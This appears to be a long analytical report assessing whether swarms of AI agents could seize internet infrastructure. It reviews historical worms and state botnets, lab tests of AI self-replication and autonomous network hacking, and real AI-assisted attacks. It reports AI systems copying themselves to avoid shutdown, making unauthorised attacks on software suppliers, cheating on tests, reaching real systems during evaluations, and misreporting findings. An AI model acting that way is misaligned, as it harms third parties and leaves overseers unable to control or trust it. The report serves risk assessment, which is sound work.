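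Slammer did its damage by sending out copies of itself so fast that it clogged networks, which led to cancelled flights and broken cash machines. It contained no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Many sites began to filter its traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion, but by then the worm had long since infected almost every machine it could.

Nobody gained the use of those machines. But Moore and colleagues warned that if a worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, it could have stayed on more than 75,000 of them, and the owners might never have identified many of the infected machines. They also calculated that a worm this fast could infect 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, even if they were thinly scattered across the internet. This weakens Dhamani's objection about variety a little, because less popular software could also be worth attacking, though the attacker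 would still need a separate exploit for each product.

### WannaCry and a stolen exploit

The people behind WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, relied even more heavily on somebody else's work. The US National Security Agency had built an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the worm spread among machines whose owners had not installed the patch within two months, and among machines running versions of Windows too old to have received it. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

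Marcus Hutchins noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it to track the infections and found that he had stopped the encryption, because the worm was built not to encrypt a machine's files if the address answered. MalwareTech estimates that WannaCry encrypted a couple of hundred thousand of the roughly three to 16 million machines it reached. Registering the address did not stop the worm from spreading, and anyone who connects a new server to the internet can still see WannaCry trying to infect it.

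Slammer and WannaCry both contained mistakes that a more careful programmer would have avoided, yet both spread around the world within a day. Patches for the flaws they exploited had been available for only six months and two months, respectively. Because many owners were slow to install them, the worms could spread without the software being especially old.

### The KV-botnet and its removal

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, used the KV-botnet to hide the source of its attacks on American communications, energy, transport and water systems. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the botnet contained hundreds of American home and small-office routers. The vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates, so their owners could not easily have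 fixed them.

The KV-botnet was tiny compared with botnets that flood websites, such as Kimwolf, which had about two million devices. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, put the botnet's main group at an average of just over 100 devices a month. Spies who want their traffic to look like it comes from an American household need to control devices in only a few homes.

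In December 2023 a court allowed the FBI to remotely delete the malware from the infected routers and block its communications. Volt Typhoon seems to have noticed almost immediately. Between 8 and 11 December the botnet's operators tried to recapture 3,045 devices, including almost a third of the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls then online. Lumen blocked traffic to the operators' servers, and Black Lotus Labs concluded that the main group of devices had stopped working. A second group, which the operators used to search for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 but kept running.

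The FBI could remove the malware but could not make the routers safe. Restarting a router undid the FBI's protective changes and left it open to the same attack, so the Justice Department urged people to throw these routers away.

Governments have broken up other botnets run by states. In January 2024 the Justice Department neutralised a network of hundreds of home and office routers controlled by Russian military intelligence. Later that year it disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices built by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, known as Flax Typhoon, who worked for a Beijing company. The hackers tried to stop the operation but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

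### What Volt Typhoon did next

Volt Typhoon soon set up new servers, and by September 2024 it was moving traffic through hacked routers in New Caledonia, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024). It also came to rely more on a method that Black Lotus Labs calls Silent Train. The group links several hacked devices into a chain, reaches its target through them and then takes the chain apart, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average. Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, adds that the group uses each chain only once and erases the traces.

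Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms companies, defence contractors and water and energy suppliers. Its lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko that Silent Train is hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

Silent Train took much more skill than breaking into obsolete routers. Volt Typhoon used zero-days against several products that organisations use to manage their networks, as well as known flaws. It also reserved certain types of device for certain places in the chain. Zetter points out that officials had called the group highly sophisticated for years while offering little evidence, and these details provide some evidence for that claim. But most of the sophistication Horka describes is in how the group organises its work and covers its tracks.

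### Salt Typhoon and the telecoms companies

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, broke into telecoms networks to spy on their customers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory issued with agencies from a dozen other countries, dates the activity to at least 2021. The hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. One of the flaws, in Cisco networking equipment, dated from 2018. In August 2025 the FBI warned that hackers working for Russia's security service, the FSB, were using the same flaw against devices that Cisco no longer supported.

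Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that "it is still the most basic vulnerabilities that provide entry points", according to CyberScoop. He estimated that Salt Typhoon's intrusions had affected more than 80 countries. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the US government had been warned four years earlier that weaknesses in national telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation.

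The evidence that Salt Typhoon got in by simple means is good but incomplete. The agencies call the hackers' initial access "a critical information gap", so they may have missed a zero-day in an intrusion they could not reconstruct. The hackers also used passwords stolen in other break-ins, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*, and several intrusions reached the systems that carriers must maintain for court-approved wiretaps.

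Getting the hackers out was harder. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that American officials began investigating in late spring 2024, but admitted in December that the group was still inside some networks and that they did not know how far it had spread. T-Mobile did better than most because it detected its intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the compromised system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

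Salt Typhoon matters more to Amodei's forecast than any botnet of cameras, because it reached the routers between networks. The group concentrated on the large backbone routers of major telecoms companies, altered many of them to keep its access, and used trusted connections between providers to move from one network to the next. Intruders can evidently gain a privileged position inside the core through flaws that their victims could have patched.

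But Salt Typhoon wanted the routers to keep working normally so that it could spy on the networks. A swarm of AI agents that used the same access to divert or block traffic on a large scale would alert the operators, who could then look for the compromised machines and disconnect them. So Salt Typhoon's years inside these networks are weak evidence that anyone could keep control of them for long without hiding.

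### The .mobi address that cost $20

Some outdated systems let someone gain a privileged position without breaking in. Public directories called WHOIS list who owns each website name. The directory for names ending in .mobi moved to a new address some years ago, and its operators let the old address expire, apparently in December 2023. In August 2024, researchers at the security company watchTowr bought it for $20.

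watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) reports that more than 135,000 systems, including government and military mail servers, sent the researchers 2.5 million queries within days. They had expected to hear from a few forgotten programs. Some certificate authorities were also using the old address to find out who owned .mobi sites, so the researchers could have obtained valid certificates for other people's sites without a BGP hijack, which the thieves who robbed KLAYswap's users had needed to get theirs.

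The researchers did not exploit this, and they later handed the address to a security organisation for safekeeping, according to PC Perspective's *How To Take Over Almost Every .mobi Site For $20* (2024). They needed some expertise to recognise how useful the old address might be, but almost none to buy it. The .mobi ending covers only a small part of the internet, and this would not work on an address whose owner keeps paying for it. Still, the case suggests that an address can expire while other systems still trust it, and an AI agent could keep checking for such addresses far longer than a person would.

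### How much outdated equipment remains

Counts of outdated equipment usually cover one product at a time. Black Lotus Labs found 6,613 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls online worldwide in December 2023. Censys counted more than 500,000 machines running the abandoned Boa web server, but that software is found in many different devices. Neither count measures how many of the machines an attacker could get into.

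Attackers use recent flaws as well as old ones. The joint advisory on Salt Typhoon, published in August 2025, lists five flaws for defenders to fix first. One was then seven years old, two were about two years old and two dated from 2024. This is a small sample from one group of hackers, but all five flaws had patches. Replacing old machines would solve only part of the problem, because newer ones need prompt updates too.

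According to Help Net Security, CISA's February 2026 order requires US federal agencies to update any edge device they can without disrupting essential work. It gave them three months to list their devices that are on CISA's register of unsupported equipment, a year to remove those whose support had already ended, and 18 months to deal with the rest. Agencies may therefore keep using some already unsupported equipment until about February 2027, a month before the period in Amodei's forecast begins. Households and small businesses are under no such order and will probably take much longer to replace theirs.

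### Grading the compromises

| Case | Age of the weakness | Skill to find it | Skill to use it | Extent and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | Six months | High | Medium | At least 75,000 machines infected but not controlled; filtering began within an hour |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Two months after the patch | High | Medium | A couple of hundred thousand machines encrypted; a switch stopped the damage but not the worm |
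| KV-botnet, to 2023 | Mostly devices past the end of support | Unclear | Medium | Hundreds of routers; main group shut down by the FBI and Lumen |
| Silent Train, from 2023 | Mixed, including zero-days | High | High | Hundreds of victims notified; continuing |
| Salt Typhoon, from 2021 | Up to seven years | High | Medium to get in, possibly high to stay | Telecoms networks in many countries; some intruders expelled, threat continuing |
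| .mobi, 2024 | About eight months | Low | Low | A trusted role for one group of websites; handed over for safekeeping |

Salt Typhoon is the clearest partial seizure among these cases. The KV-botnet lasted long enough to count as one but was very small, and Slammer and WannaCry infected many machines without giving their creators lasting control. The "medium" skill rating for the KV-botnet is a judgement based on its choice of targets, because public accounts describe the routers in more detail than how the hackers got into them.

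### Why states ran the longest intrusions

Old systems lower the skill needed to break in. An unremarkable programmer wrote the Slammer worm using someone else's exploit, and Salt Typhoon entered some of the world's largest telecoms companies through flaws that had been public for years. But well-funded states carried out the longest intrusions. In *Major Cyber Incident*, Bamber and Shelley (2026) date Volt Typhoon's campaign from mid-2021 to the present, more than five years.

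Part of the explanation is motive. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, whereas a spy gains by staying quiet. If criminals had wanted to stay hidden in telecoms companies for years, some of them might have managed it. An infection can also last without any skill. WannaCry is still spreading nine years after its makers stopped benefiting from it, and Conficker, a worm from 2008, survived long after defenders had cut off its controllers. But a worm that nobody can direct causes trouble without giving anyone control of the machines it infects.

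States also spent money on hiding their operations. When Volt Typhoon's operators noticed the FBI's removal, they spent eight hours on the first day trying to reverse it. They later built and dismantled chains of devices every day, and chose victims of military value, many of them in Hawaii, California and Texas. Horka told Kapko that all this effort went into making the operations "difficult to discover and trace" rather than into reaching the final targets. Such work takes staff, planning and patience over several years, which an attacker can't get by copying an exploit from the internet.

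AI agents might supply some of that labour cheaply. Rebuilding chains of hacked routers and erasing logs is repetitive work, and agents can do it without breaks. The premise that people of modest skill have captured large numbers of machines would then matter less, because agents would be replacing the rest of a state's staff as well as its programmers.

Even so, a swarm that held most of the internet's networks could not survive the way Volt Typhoon did. The group stayed hidden by holding very little at a time, and Horka says that the number of devices in use at any one moment was "effectively close to zero".

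## What AI agents have done unaided in tests

People, or simple programs they had written, carried out all the seizures described so far. Since 2025 researchers have tested how much of that work AI agents can do alone, usually by building a small private network and giving an agent a goal to achieve on it.

The tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Copying a model onto a machine the agent can already access mostly means installing software. It is harder if the agent must first break into the machine. An agent that has to work through a whole network must break in and install the model many times, with nobody to correct its mistakes.

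### Copying onto an open machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems the easiest version of the task. They asked each system to make a running copy of itself on a second machine it could already access, but did not explain how. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered requests.

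Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 systems managed to copy themselves. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Also in 2025, AISI found that none of seven leading models could perform every component of replication. Its tests included tasks that the Fudan systems did not have to do, such as stealing a model's weights and keeping access to a machine after getting in, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The Fudan study is good evidence that even fairly weak models could install themselves on an open machine by early 2025, but it is no evidence that they could get into a closed one.

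### Breaking in first

Jeffrey Ladish's group, Palisade Research, told agents to break into a server through a flaw in its website and then install a working AI model there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,000 of these experiments.

| Model | Released | Refused | Working copies, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 36 runs | 2 of 36 (6%) |
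| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
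| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Only the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it could hack a server and set up an AI model, not whether it could escape from Anthropic.

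The Claude models improved mostly at installing a working copy after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two, because it usually failed to transfer the other model's files or get them running. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and left a working copy in 29.

The researchers made the test easy for the agents. They built each website with a single simple flaw and gave the server none of the usual defences. The website also held a login for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The instructions named the target, so the agents did not have to search for one. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable hardware would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

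The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian server. The model broke into the American server and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next copy to the Indian one. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

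That one success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would work. In separate laboratory runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first link, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try at each link, all three would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. A copy that could keep trying would succeed much more often, as long as nobody noticed its failures.

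### Spreading through a mixed network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), by Guan, Blanchard and other Toronto researchers, describes a more realistic test of a prototype worm they built around a freely downloadable model. The test used an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one kind of weakness common in real companies. Some had known software flaws, including the one that WannaCry exploited, and others had mistakes in their settings or default credentials.

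The researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days. They did this 15 times. On average, the worm:

- correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines
- gained administrator control of 23.1
- installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network.

The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained control in only 44%. In about two-thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, often by writing faulty code. It still captured most of the network because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier attempts had failed to break into.

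This result weakens Numa Dhamani's objection about variety, because the worm worked out its attacks as it went. It also used flaws discovered after its model was trained. On three extra machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, it read public information about the flaws and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

But this variety slowed the worm, which took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. By comparison, Slammer infected about 75,000 machines in half an hour. Guan and colleagues point out that the slow spread gives defenders more time to react, but they expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve.

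Conditions on the network also favoured the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and reachable from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. To save hardware, every copy of the worm in the main runs used a model running on the researchers' own processors. In a separate test of whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

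Other choices limited the worm. The researchers used an unaltered model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor, and newer models would probably write fewer faulty attacks. They also gave the worm no means of hiding, to make their work less useful to criminals, so the experiment gives little idea of how hard a stealthy version would be to catch.

### Long attacks on company networks

AISI tests whether agents can carry out a long attack from beginning to end on simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where each step makes the next possible. An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, describes the first two ranges. One imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and the other an industrial control system that takes seven.

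AISI named the company network The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, the result Marcus Hutchins used to argue that AI attacks were too expensive. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Both networks were undefended, and the agents began with access to them.

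AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had captured it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

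GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Hutchins had estimated that each of Mythos Preview's attempts on an easier network cost $2,500 to $12,500. The two figures may not include the same costs, but the difference is large enough to undermine his argument that criminals would do better to hire people.

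Zero Energy is the best evidence so far that agents can break into a reasonably secure network without help, but the test had three limitations. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9 reports that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not expect the same results.

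Criminals could use open-weight models instead, but these lag behind on hacking tasks. In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI was testing GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. If the same gap held, open-weight models would match that model between about January and April 2027, around the start of the period in Amodei's forecast. This projection is rough, and AISI warns that its measurement does not predict whether open-weight models will make sudden jumps like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

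### Power and water systems

An agent that could capture office computers might still fail against the specialised machines that run a water plant or power station. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a study of ten unnamed AI models. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the researchers gave the models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together attacks with particular goals.

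The study included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2%, and the best American one in 5.2%. A model's general reputation was evidently a poor guide to its ability at this task. Because Frenos withheld the models' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the three best are available to the public.

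The models only planned these attacks. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that an agent can carry one out, although that test involved a single simulated system. Anthropic says researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, have also used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, but people directed that work, so Claude was not acting unaided.

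A successful attack on one plant would fall far short of a national disaster. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a cyberattack on the American grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused. The hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei forecasts would require an even larger outage or damage to many industries at once.

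### Finding flaws nobody knew about

In the Palisade and Toronto tests, agents dealt with weaknesses that the researchers had planted. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
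| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the "hard" tasks than on the "medium" ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI model. Both models failed the elite tasks, so the newest agents still had limits when Irregular tested them. But finding any unknown flaw in a real product counts as high-skill work on this scale, and GPT-6 Astra did it fairly often.

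OpenAI reached a similar judgement about Astra, making it the first model to receive the company's "Critical" rating for hacking ability, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. A model qualifies if it can independently find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack on a difficult target from a general goal. OpenAI benefits commercially from appearing to have a powerful model, but the rating also obliges it to adopt stronger safeguards, and results from AISI and Irregular support the rating.

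### What the tests leave out

Nobody tried to remove the agent from the networks in the Palisade, Toronto and AISI experiments. The tests therefore don't show how long an agent would last against defenders, which matters most for Amodei's word "persistent". An agent that captures a network in five hours may be much less successful if an engineer disconnects the first machine after ten minutes. The Toronto worm was easy to spot because it contacted its other copies in unusual ways and reused the same passwords on many machines. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges.

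The agents also had a lot of help finding targets. Palisade named the server to attack, agents in AISI's first two ranges started with access to the network, and every machine Toronto's worm could choose was vulnerable. On the internet, weak machines are scattered among billions of addresses. Mirai could try huge numbers of useless addresses because each attempt used almost no resources. An agent that has to reason at length about each machine cannot try as many, and these experiments did not measure how much that would slow it down.

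Failure also has fewer consequences in a test than in a real attack. If an agent makes a mistake in a test, the researchers record a failed run and reset the machine, or another copy tries again. AISI notes that its earlier ranges did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. Outside a test, a failed attempt can warn the owner, who may then fix the weakness or share details of the attack with others. A success rate of 44% per attempt is much less useful to an attacker if the failures reveal the attack. This matters less for GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its runs, though a successful run can still include mistakes that could set off alarms.

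People chose the goal in nearly all these tests, but the exceptions matter. Pan and colleagues observed some systems copying themselves without explicit instructions after learning, during an unrelated task, that people intended to shut them down. By contrast, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, as Air and colleagues point out. More recently, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Taking forbidden steps is still some way from deciding unprompted to build a botnet. But Rahul Madduluri thinks shortcuts such as attacks on suppliers could do global damage, so the tendency is worrying even if the agent has no wish to take over.

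Agents sometimes cheat, so their scores can overstate the skill a test is meant to measure. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them broke the rules in some hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Still, cheating at rates like these could explain only a small part of the improvement on Zero Energy, from no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

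Making tests more realistic can also endanger outsiders. AISI used to give agents internet access during some tests, as a real attacker would have. It tightened its controls on that access after agents acted against real people and systems, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Researchers so have good reason to keep agents on closed networks, even though tests there cannot show how an agent would cope with the open internet.

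Some of these limits make agents look less capable than they are. Palisade did not adapt its software to particular models, and Frenos also used a fairly simple setup. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further when AISI let them use more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. A determined attacker could spend more than a research group does, so under the same easy conditions, the attacker's agents may succeed more often than the published rates suggest.

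### Which skill grades have agents reached?

| Test | What the agents did | Skill | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2025 | Copied themselves onto open machines | No break-in needed | Delegated |
| Palisade, 2026 | Broke into weak servers and installed a model | Low to medium | Delegated |
| Toronto, 2026 | Spread to about 20 of 33 machines | Medium | Delegated, with some choice of targets |
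| Zero Energy, 2026 | Captured a more secure company network | Medium, possibly high | Delegated |
| Frenos, 2026 | Planned attacks on industrial systems | Not graded, since the models carried nothing out | Delegated |
| Irregular, 2026 | Found unknown flaws in real products | High, but not on the hardest tasks | Delegated |

Today's agents should be able to carry out low-skill takeovers, such as building the kind of botnets that beginners made from Mirai's published code. None of the tests here involved taking over hundreds of thousands of cameras, but breaking into one that way is simpler than much of what the Toronto worm did.

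Agents have also reached the medium grade. The Toronto worm adapted known attacks for a much wider range of weaknesses than the people behind Slammer and WannaCry did. It ran on an open-weight model, so using this ability no longer requires a company's permission. This largely supports the premise that agents are as skilled as the people who built past botnets, at least at breaking into machines.

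The evidence for high skill comes from a few of the newest private models. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws, as Volt Typhoon did, but that group also stayed hidden for years. Irregular's set of 22 short exercises includes evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. These results are weak evidence that a model could stay hidden for years, since none of these tests lasted longer than about a week.

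The Palisade chain and the Toronto worm were the most autonomous. Palisade's copies ran on the servers they had captured, but the researchers had chosen those servers. The Toronto worm picked its own route through the network but relied on the researchers' processors in its main runs. Neither experiment tested an agent that both chose where to spread and ran on captured machines, so neither reached the independent grade.

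None of the tests described here covers internet routing, so they are not direct evidence of whether an agent could carry out a BGP hijack. Agents have shown the necessary skill on other tasks, but the tests did not require them to gain a privileged position, either by persuading a provider to connect them or by taking over a network that other providers already trusted.

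## What AI agents have done on real networks

AI agents have attacked real organisations in two kinds of situation. Criminals and spies have used them against victims, and agents that AI companies were testing have reached outsiders' systems. The attacks by criminals and spies show how much of an attack people can already hand over to agents. The test incidents are more relevant to Amodei's forecast, because he fears a swarm that attacks outsiders without anyone telling it to.

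Judging an agent's autonomy requires knowing who set the goal, who chose the targets and who supplied the computing power.

### The spying campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a hacking group was using Claude to break into organisations. It concluded that the Chinese state was backing the group, and published its account in November as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

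The operators chose the targets and Claude did most of the rest. It searched for weaknesses, tried to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data it found, mainly with ordinary open-source tools. *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, from ISACA, a professional association for security and audit staff, puts the AI's share of each operation at 80–90%. People stepped in at four to six points per intrusion, for instance to decide whether to start exploiting a weakness or which data to take.

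That percentage measures the amount of work, and someone who makes only five decisions can still be steering the attack. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since, given how reliably the newest models take over AISI's simulated networks.

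Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closing the group's accounts as it found them and alerting the victims. This is the restraint on users of commercial models that Rob T. Lee described. But Anthropic had to notice the misuse first, and outsiders have to take its word for most of the story. According to Anthropic, the group delegated the operation to AI, with people approving the most important steps.

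### A hacking tool anyone could download

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it for free in July 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and a team of AI agents turns it into commands and carries them out.

By August, attackers were using ARTEX without permission. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, lists ten industries that attackers have targeted with it, including banking, healthcare, energy and telecommunications. Some intruders gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, intruders took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

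In another case, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. Rahul Madduluri worries most about this kind of attack, which involves a supplier. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further accounts. A later copy, published on 19 November in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. If the later wording is a correction, the case is good evidence that attackers try to reach many organisations through one supplier, but not that they succeeded here.

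Spies use ARTEX too. Microsoft reported that a Chinese hacking group it calls Storm-0940 had used the tool against hundreds of organisations. The agents helped find targets, tested passwords and explored the systems they got into. In its *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says none of these techniques is new. The centre is concerned that attackers can now link them together and repeat them against one organisation after another.

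The centre also stresses that people still "choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation". This is compatible with agents searching for targets if the agents list candidates and people decide which to attack. This is delegated operation, though the agents do more of the target selection than in the 2025 campaign.

After reports of misuse, the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The FBI adds that modified versions and a commercial edition are circulating, and that researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the public internet in early November. Some of those panels probably belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

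The FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. If so, someone with low skill can now start an attack that once needed medium skill. Much the same thing happened with Mirai's published code.

### Who supplies the AI

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user has to connect it to one. It works with Claude and GPT, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI singles out DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable enough and fairly cheap, and have no obvious safeguards against this use.

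Attackers evidently don't need the most capable model, which supports the argument that a fairly weak one is enough against poorly protected targets. This also makes blocking accounts less effective than it was in 2025, when Anthropic could shut out a group that depended on Claude. An ARTEX user who loses one account can connect the same tool to a different model.

Someone still has to pay for the computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says these attacks are cheap largely because attackers can combine free hacking tools with cheap open models or use "illegal API resellers", who sell access to AI models without permission. An attacker with a stolen or resold account shifts some of the cost to someone else, but the model normally runs in a data centre, not on the victims' machines.

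### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 22 September, the journalist Alexander Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC announced in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which Martin covered in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with ARTEX and similar tools, and ARTEX was reportedly also behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks the NCSC described caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use.

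In September, Canada's cyber centre warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet, in a campaign that affected energy, water and food companies, among others. In November, it reported that servers running ARTEX had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. It had not identified who was responsible, and noted that the targeted organisations had not necessarily been compromised. Markovic (2026) reported in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* that, at the start of December, the government confirmed a breach of NEXCOL, its export controls system, while investigating suspected AI activity on its networks. AI's role in the breach is less certain.

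CSIRT Italia, the incident response team of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, warned on 24 November that AI agents could compromise many systems within a few hours, according to Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026). The next day, Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) reported that investigators had found traces of AI agents in attacks on Italian targets. Andrea Quacivi, who heads the agency, told the leaders of companies and public bodies that their "technological debt", the backlog of outdated systems they had put off replacing, could now prove fatal.

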